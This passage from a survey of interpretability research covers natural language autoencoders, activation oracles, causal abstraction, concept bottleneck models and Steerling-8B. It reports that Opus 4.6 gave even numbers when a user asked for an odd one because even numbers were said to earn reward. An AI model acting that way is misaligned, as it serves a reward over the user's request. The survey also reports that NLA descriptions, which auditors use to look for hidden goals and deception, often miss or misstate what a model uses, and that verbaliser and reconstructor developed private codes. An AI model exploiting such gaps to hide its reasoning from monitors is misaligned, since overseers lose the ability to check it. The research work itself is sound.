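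A direction that carries the idea of a mouse might promote the word "mouse" regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so promoting the edited words does not explain the result. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

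### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It learns from questions with known answers, such as questions about instructions in a hidden prompt. An auditor who suspects something can ask the oracle about it directly, while an NLA's output may not include it.

The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may just guess yes. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked gives stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers, although they had been trained only with a simple method on one narrow dataset. Oracles trained from an NLA did better than those trained from the untrained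 model, but a form of pretraining that takes less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked about as well.

### Enough to identify, but not to describe

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation. They imagine describing an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those two words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

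*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will understand an activation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "Texas" and "Ohio" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the descriptions learns something false.

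The steering experiments are better evidence than the score because they test predictions about the original model. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that such experiments still don't confirm every claim in the text. The "penalty" edit shows that something connected with reward affects the choice of number, but this could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief about reward. Similarly, an activation that seems to represent "this is a test" may only represent that the prompt is formatted like a benchmark.

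Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. But auditors most want NLAs for finding hidden goals and deception, where other checks may not exist. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the words that identify an activation from the claims about what it does, and marking those claims as untested until an intervention confirms them. This would be useful, and the reconstructor makes the intervention fairly easy.

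### How often the claims are wrong

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text the original model had read. For the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different names, all wrong. Some unsupported claims may still be true, and the check covers only claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

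The same descriptions contain much correct information. A judge given only the description picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

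The effect of training on the error rate is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Both can increase together because a false detail can still improve the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The reward therefore favours claims close to the truth, even false ones.

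Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions are accurate enough to expose a false account. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true statements and eight false variants of each, which changed one or two claims. A judge that saw only the NLA's description then had to pick out the true one. The score is

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

where A is how often the judge ranks the true statement above a false one, and F is the same figure when the judge sees a description of some other conversation. If A is 0.615 and F is 0.56, the gain is about 12%. That was the result for Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. Matching a statement to the right conversation was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions identify an activation well but say little that would rule out a slightly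 false account of it.

An activation oracle did no better, with a gain of 19% for Gemma. Denamganaï tested it at a layer it had not been trained on and gave it only the generic request "Describe this text." A well-chosen question might produce a better result.

### Do the descriptions track what the model uses?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from one of the released NLAs by replacing each with a false alternative and reconstructing the activation from the edited description. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The score collapsed when the content words were masked but not when the descriptions were paraphrased, so the reconstruction depends mainly on the general meaning. The 2% is a lower bound, because when an activation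 was known to contain a topic, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also be missing from the activation, since probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic.

More worryingly, Dingeto found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. This happened in all five standard training runs in a small artificial setting where every fact was known. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%. Evidence from full-sized NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in Gemma's NLA but not in Qwen's, and these conventions did not explain why the descriptions failed to expose false statements.

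Dingeto's test shows which words the reconstructor depends on, but not which information the original model uses. A reconstructor might need the word "Texas" to rebuild an activation even if no later layer of the model used that information.

Tests with misleading hints check more directly whether a description reports what caused the model's answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran them without it to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could read this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little of this information. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Scores rose early in training, but neither longer training nor an improved NLA raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what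 a model would have done otherwise. They cite the CHIVE experiments, in which NLAs did not help to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that, at least in some models, the information is present but the verbaliser omits it.

### Attempts at repair

**Modelling a distribution.** Lek and colleagues point out that the standard reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected squared error with or without the description. Their Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between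 right and up, "horizontal" helps by making right more likely. The table compares their standard NLAs with Flow-NLA.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

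Flow-NLA mostly prevents the increase in unsupported claims during training, but does little to reduce those already present after the warm start. Most claims are still unsupported. The new reward still favours any wording that helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true.

**Training the model to be decodable.** Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbaliser. While the model learns to predict text, small linear readouts learn to predict chosen facts from one of its layers, and the model's weights adjust to make this easier. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, with no private codes. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. About 45% of the words the verbaliser reported had appeared there, compared with 6% without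 RECAP, and the model's prediction loss barely changed.

Independent probes did better than the verbaliser. They gave true claims a higher score than false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP, so an auditor could use them to check what the verbaliser writes. However, RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set, and the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training unless the readouts stayed in place. Making a fact readable also doesn't make the model use it, since replacing the activation that held the chosen facts hardly changed its behaviour.

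**More layers and positions.** A standard NLA reads one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. A short final phase of training also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Together, these changes beat the standard NLA on most of their tests and made claims about the text substantially more accurate.

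The accuracy reward worked only when used sparingly. One test passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and the standard NLA placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. An NLA that received the accuracy reward throughout training avoided this mistake by writing only of a "likely university setting". More input made copying easier. A version that read 12 neighbouring tokens (words or word pieces) quoted 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. An NLA could get much of its score by quoting, since a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token version's descriptions.

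Longer training did not always help either. The descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and about the methods the model used in mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

### Do parts of the text match parts of the activation?

If the text inherited compositional structure from the activation, combining activations would combine their descriptions predictably. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the verbaliser's text included "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 combinations, the text included the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when they used the activations at the words themselves. It almost never included the subtracted word. The expected word still appeared about 80% of the time in cases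 where the added activation (the one for "woman" in the example) would not have produced it alone. The effect was weaker at later tokens in all but the largest model.

This shows that the verbaliser produces sensible text for sums and differences of activations. It is weaker evidence that parts of the text correspond to parts of the activation. If "king" plus "woman" minus "man" is close to the activation for "queen", a verbaliser that treated every activation as an indivisible whole would also produce "queen". A stricter test would combine concepts that no single familiar word covers, such as a colour, a shape and a position, and check whether the text mentions all three.

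Such a test should also cover binding, since a description can contain the right words and still mix up who did what. Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of closely related passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After training, a judge typically gave the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability when given the right description as when given the related passage's description. So the descriptions carry some information beyond the topic, though the result does not show which part of an activation that information came from.

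Evidence for the other direction, from text to activation, is limited. The rhyme experiment changed several related words at once. The reward experiment changed only one idea and had the predicted effect, but the researchers measured only the answer, not whether the rest of the activation stayed the same. Dingeto changed single claims, which usually had almost no effect on the reconstruction, and did not use these changes to steer the model.

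None of these studies changed one clause of a description and checked both that the matching behaviour changed and that unrelated behaviour did not. The tools for this already exist. Researchers could remove different subsets of a description's passages and measure how close the effects on the reconstruction are to additive, as Ma and colleagues did for SAE features. They could then steer the original model with the change each passage makes to the reconstruction, and compare the results with the claims in that passage.

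## Can both properties be built into a network?

Researchers can train a network to compute its output from named concepts, and a language model with 8 billion parameters now does this with a modest loss in performance. But only the last step of the model's computation is guaranteed to work this way, and a concept can carry more information than its name suggests.

A short and true explanation of a network needs parts that cause the output and that the network reuses for many inputs. A compositional code explains nothing if the network doesn't use its parts, as in the earlier example of a network that recognised red squares with a single neuron. A causal variable can also explain very little. Suppose a network adds three digits by looking up the total in a table of 1,000 rows and storing it in one neuron. Changing the neuron changes the answer exactly as expected, but a full account of how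 the network found the total would have to repeat the table.

### Diagrams with meaningful parts

Sean Tull and colleagues describe models of this kind in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They draw a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes for the processes that compute them. Anyone can draw any network this way, down to single neurons, so a diagram alone is not an explanation. The diagram also needs an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each wire, such as brightness, and ideally to each value, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. If every part has a meaning, they call the model compositionally interpretable. Decision trees and linear models usually qualify, and so do causal models with named variables.

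In the earlier algorithm for adding three digits, for example, one box adds x and y to give S, and another adds S and z to give the output. No wire leads from z to the box that computes S, so z cannot affect S. Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. It rarely applies to ordinary networks, because almost everything in them connects to everything else.

Diagram surgery means replacing a part of the diagram and recomputing the rest. An investigator can set S to 9, for example, or replace a whole box. If the first box multiplies instead of adding, the output for (1, 2, 3) changes from 6 to 5.

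Rewriting uses known equations between parts to prove something about the whole. The first box gives the same result for (x, y) as for (y, x), so exchanging x and y never changes the output. This can be known without testing all 1,000 inputs.

Rewriting would be most valuable for language. In a short example text from Tull and colleagues, Bob is in the kitchen, Claire is in the garden, and Alice then follows Bob. Suppose a model's component for "follows" always gives the follower the other person's location, and its component for "Where is Alice?" always returns Alice's location. Then the model will answer "the kitchen", and the same proof works for other people and rooms. Such rules do not combine in an ordinary network. A loan model might classify employed homeowners as reliable and approve applicants described as reliable, yet reject an employed homeowner, because nothing forces it to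 base its decision on its classification of reliability.

Tull and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that rewriting works in practice, except in simple models where it amounts to following the input through each step. The rules could come from the model's design, from training that rewards the model for satisfying them, or from experiments on a trained model. If the rules hold only approximately, the errors may build up over a long proof.

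The account also does not guarantee short explanations. Tull and colleagues treat size as a separate matter and count even a huge set of rules as interpretable if every rule has a meaning, so by their standard the table of 1,000 sums is interpretable too.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

A clear diagram of an algorithm is useful only if the network works as the diagram shows. Causal abstraction requires the two to agree under matching interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation called mechanism-level abstraction. It requires each rule of the algorithm to have its own part of the network, which takes only the matching inputs and produces the matching result.

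Suppose a direct network computes S = x + y, while a roundabout network computes

p = x + y + z

q = z

S = p − q

Both networks then output S + z. In both, S equals x + y for every input, and setting S to 9 makes the output 9 + z, so the algorithm is an ordinary causal abstraction of both. But the roundabout network has no part that computes S from x and y alone, because it adds z and then cancels it. This matters if something disturbs q. With q stuck at 0, z is not cancelled, and the input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 6 and an output of 9. If S depended only on x and y, S would still be 3 and the output 6.

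Lorenz and Tull proved which abstractions extend to mechanisms. In a deterministic model such as a neural network, the condition is that the neurons for one variable influence the neurons for another only through the neurons for the second variable's direct causes. The roundabout network fails this condition because z reaches S without passing through x or y. Lorenz and Tull also show that a network whose mechanisms fit together in the right way will automatically match the algorithm under interventions, so an investigator could check the network piece by piece. Englberger and Dhami independently reached a similar definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. They point out that an abstraction of such an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original network.

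Lorenz and Tull leave open how many useful abstractions meet their condition. The condition depends on whether a connection exists, not on how strong it is, so a densely connected network will tend to fail it even if the unwanted connections are very weak. The condition is therefore more promising as a rule for designing networks than as a test for existing ones.

### Whose concepts?

A diagram with named parts helps only people who understand the names. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that a representation is interpretable only relative to a particular person's concepts. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which may mean nothing to the patient. People's concepts also need not be the true causes of the data. Few of us know the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but we can all use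 the concept of redness.

They picture a person who has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the network's variables. The person turns one knob at a time and tries to work out which variable deserves the same name. This is possible if each variable M that the network uses to communicate has the form

M = μ(G, N)

where G is one of the person's concepts, N is independent noise and μ is some function. Marconato and colleagues call the representation aligned if it meets two conditions:

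- **Separation.** As long as G stays fixed, changing anything else leaves M unchanged.
- **Order.** As G increases, the average value of M always rises or always falls.

Disentanglement usually means separation alone, which Marconato and colleagues show is not enough. For example, a variable might depend only on brightness but have the value 0.7 for dark images, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.4 for bright ones. It satisfies separation, but someone watching its value could not tell whether an increase means a brighter or a darker image. The order condition rules this out, but it makes sense only for concepts whose values have an order. Occupation, for instance, would first have to be turned into a set of yes-or-no concepts.

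The argument seems right, and it is a reason not to call a network interpretable without saying to whom. It also makes alignment hard to check, because labels from a public dataset reflect how its annotators used a word, which may differ from how a given expert uses it.

### Forcing predictions through concepts

The most direct way to give a network named parts is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Training requires labels for both, and penalises errors in both. If the second network is a weighted sum, then

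score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

and the explanation lists each concept's contribution, wᵢcᵢ. Users can also correct a concept that the network got wrong and recompute the answer.

A strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy because the answer may depend on information outside the listed concepts. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that add an unlabelled side channel for the missing information. The network may then use the channel instead of the concepts, so some designs train the channel to contain no information about the concepts.

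Leakage is harder to prevent. It happens when a concept variable carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose a hiring model has a variable for "has a degree" that is 0.91 for men with degrees and 0.93 for women with degrees. The variable is always correct when rounded to yes or no, but a later step that treats values above 0.92 differently can discriminate by gender while the explanation mentions only degrees.

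Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment with images of a white shape on a black background. Researchers trained a network to extract the shape and its size, using full labels for both, and then froze it. A second network used these two concepts to predict whether the shape was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size are irrelevant to that question, yet the second network did better than chance. This leakage can be measured as the extra accuracy that the best possible predictor gains from concepts that should be useless for the task. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts do not leak. The usual measure, how often the concepts match their labels, cannot detect leakage.

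An ordinary bottleneck also treats concepts as separate inputs to the answer, so it cannot represent one concept influencing another. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) connect the concepts in a causal graph, a design they earlier called causal concept embedding models. In the hiring example, experience could affect the score through a degree, and a user could ask the model what more experience would change. Dominici and colleagues report that these models generalise as well as networks without such structure.

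A readable graph may still misrepresent the world. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues object in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that concept-based models generally fail to capture the real causes behind the data. They call a model causally transparent if its user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure also matches the world. If experience and degrees go together because of parents' wealth, a model that computes degrees from experience is transparent but unreliable. Its graph correctly explains the model's scores, but applicants who relied on it for advice would be misled.

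### Training in an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al.) introduced interchange intervention training, which imposes an algorithm on the network instead of a list of concepts. The researcher first chooses which neurons should hold a variable such as S. Training performs interchange interventions on those neurons and adjusts the network's weights whenever the output differs from the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, never changes the weights.

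Because the researcher fixes the location of S in advance, no flexible alignment map can create a false match. The method performed best among the training methods that Geiger and colleagues compared on images, navigation commands and logical inference, so the added structure did not reduce accuracy there. But the method does not prevent leakage, because the chosen neurons could hold x and y side by side, as BERT held two words in an earlier experiment, and every swap would still succeed. It also requires a known algorithm, which nobody has for most of what a language model does.

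### Adding concepts to an existing model

Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, add concepts to image generators with a small "context module" placed just before the part that draws the image. The training images come in groups, one of ordinary images and one for each concept that somebody has changed, such as the colour of the background. The module works in three steps:

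1. It turns random numbers into one independent influence per concept.
2. It combines the influences into concepts, using weights that all the groups share plus a special set for each changed concept.
3. It converts the concepts linearly into the activation from which the generator draws.

The user intervenes on a concept by cutting the other concepts' influence on it and switching to its special weights. Doing this for two concepts at once composes the interventions, even though no training image includes both changes.

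The researchers compared generated images with real images they had held back. The table gives the distance between the two sets after changing one concept and after changing two, and the error in reconstructing images. Lower values are better for all three measures.

| Model | Simple shapes: one, two, reconstruction | 3D objects: one, two, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Module, trained from scratch | 0.063, 0.081, 0.519 | 0.014, 0.051, 0.528 |
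| Module added, all weights retrained | 0.059, 0.086, 0.518 | 0.031, 0.063, 0.549 |
| Module added, other weights frozen | 0.086, 0.132, 0.559 | 0.048, 0.063, 0.609 |
| Ordinary model, same images | 0.166, 0.248, 0.446 | 0.049, 0.056, 0.559 |

On simple shapes, the module trained from scratch reduced the distance for new pairs of changes by two-thirds but raised the reconstruction error by 16%. Some of the reduction is unsurprising, because the ordinary model has no setting for a single concept. On 3D objects, the reduction for pairs was small. The two faster versions, which take between a tenth and a half of the computing time, did slightly worse than the ordinary model on pairs of changes to 3D objects, although Markham and colleagues write that these versions consistently beat it.

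The module learns how much each independent influence affects each concept, but not which concept causes which. An applicant therefore could not learn from it whether experience leads to degrees or the reverse. The distance also compares whole sets of images, so it does not show that a particular image kept its other properties when one concept changed.

### A language model with built-in concepts

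The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). To build a list of concepts broad enough for general text, the team first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens.

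The concepts sit between the main network and the final step that scores each possible word. The score of a word y is exactly

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

where φᵢ(y) is the contribution of concept i and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose "Paris" scores 7, with 4 from "France", 2 from "capital cities" and 1 from the remainder. Removing "France" must then lower the score to 3. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept in the same way to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

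Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in masked words, so an investigator can measure a word's influence by masking it without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This avoids a common weakness of explanations that delete parts of an input.

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for what they call inherent interpretability. The variables in an explanation must be part of the computation, the explanation must predict the effects of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. The variables' names must be accurate, and the named variables must account for enough of the output. If the network's final step adds up the named variables, the first two conditions are met automatically, at least for that step, but the names could still be wrong. If the variable called "France" also carried information about tourism, the sum would still be correct, but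 the explanation would be incomplete.

### Capability and bypassing

Evidence from Steerling-8B suggests that designed structure makes a model slightly weaker, but that the penalty does not grow as models improve, though many researchers have assumed it would. Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that stayed the same across the range. The extra parts also make up a smaller share of larger models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a tiny model of the Steerling type has 6.07 million parameters, 44% more than the 4.21 million in the plain version. In Steerling-8B, the concept module makes up 4% of the parameters.

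Steerling-8B's average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap combines any performance lost to the concepts with the effect of less training. The matched models are better evidence, but they do not reach the scale of today's leading systems, which are far more capable than any model with 8 billion parameters. A small loss at this scale makes it unlikely that interpretable structure always severely reduces performance, but how much it would reduce the performance of leading systems is still unknown.

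The worry that a network will bypass its concepts is better founded. Encouragingly, larger models drew more of their predictions from concepts and less from the remainder. But a network can also bypass a concept through leakage, which would not show up in the share of the score that passes through named variables.

A network can represent its concepts accurately but barely use them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a control that added a placebo concept to a model with two concepts about motion, "lead or lag" and "climb or dive". The table compares the model with and without a training step called alignment.

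| Measure | With alignment | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for "lead or lag" | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Accuracy for "climb or dive" | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Disentanglement (1 is perfect) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Prediction error | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Effect of the concepts | 67.0% | 0.9% |

Only the measure of effect distinguished the two versions, which would have seemed equally interpretable based on accuracy and disentanglement alone. Even concepts that designers build into a network therefore need to be tested by intervention.

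The sum in Steerling-8B guarantees that its concepts affect the score, but it does not show how the model arrived at them. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable. Because a plain sum loses bindings, the model must also compute them in the layers before the concept module. To learn why the model activated "France", an investigator still has to study those layers with the same methods used for any other network.
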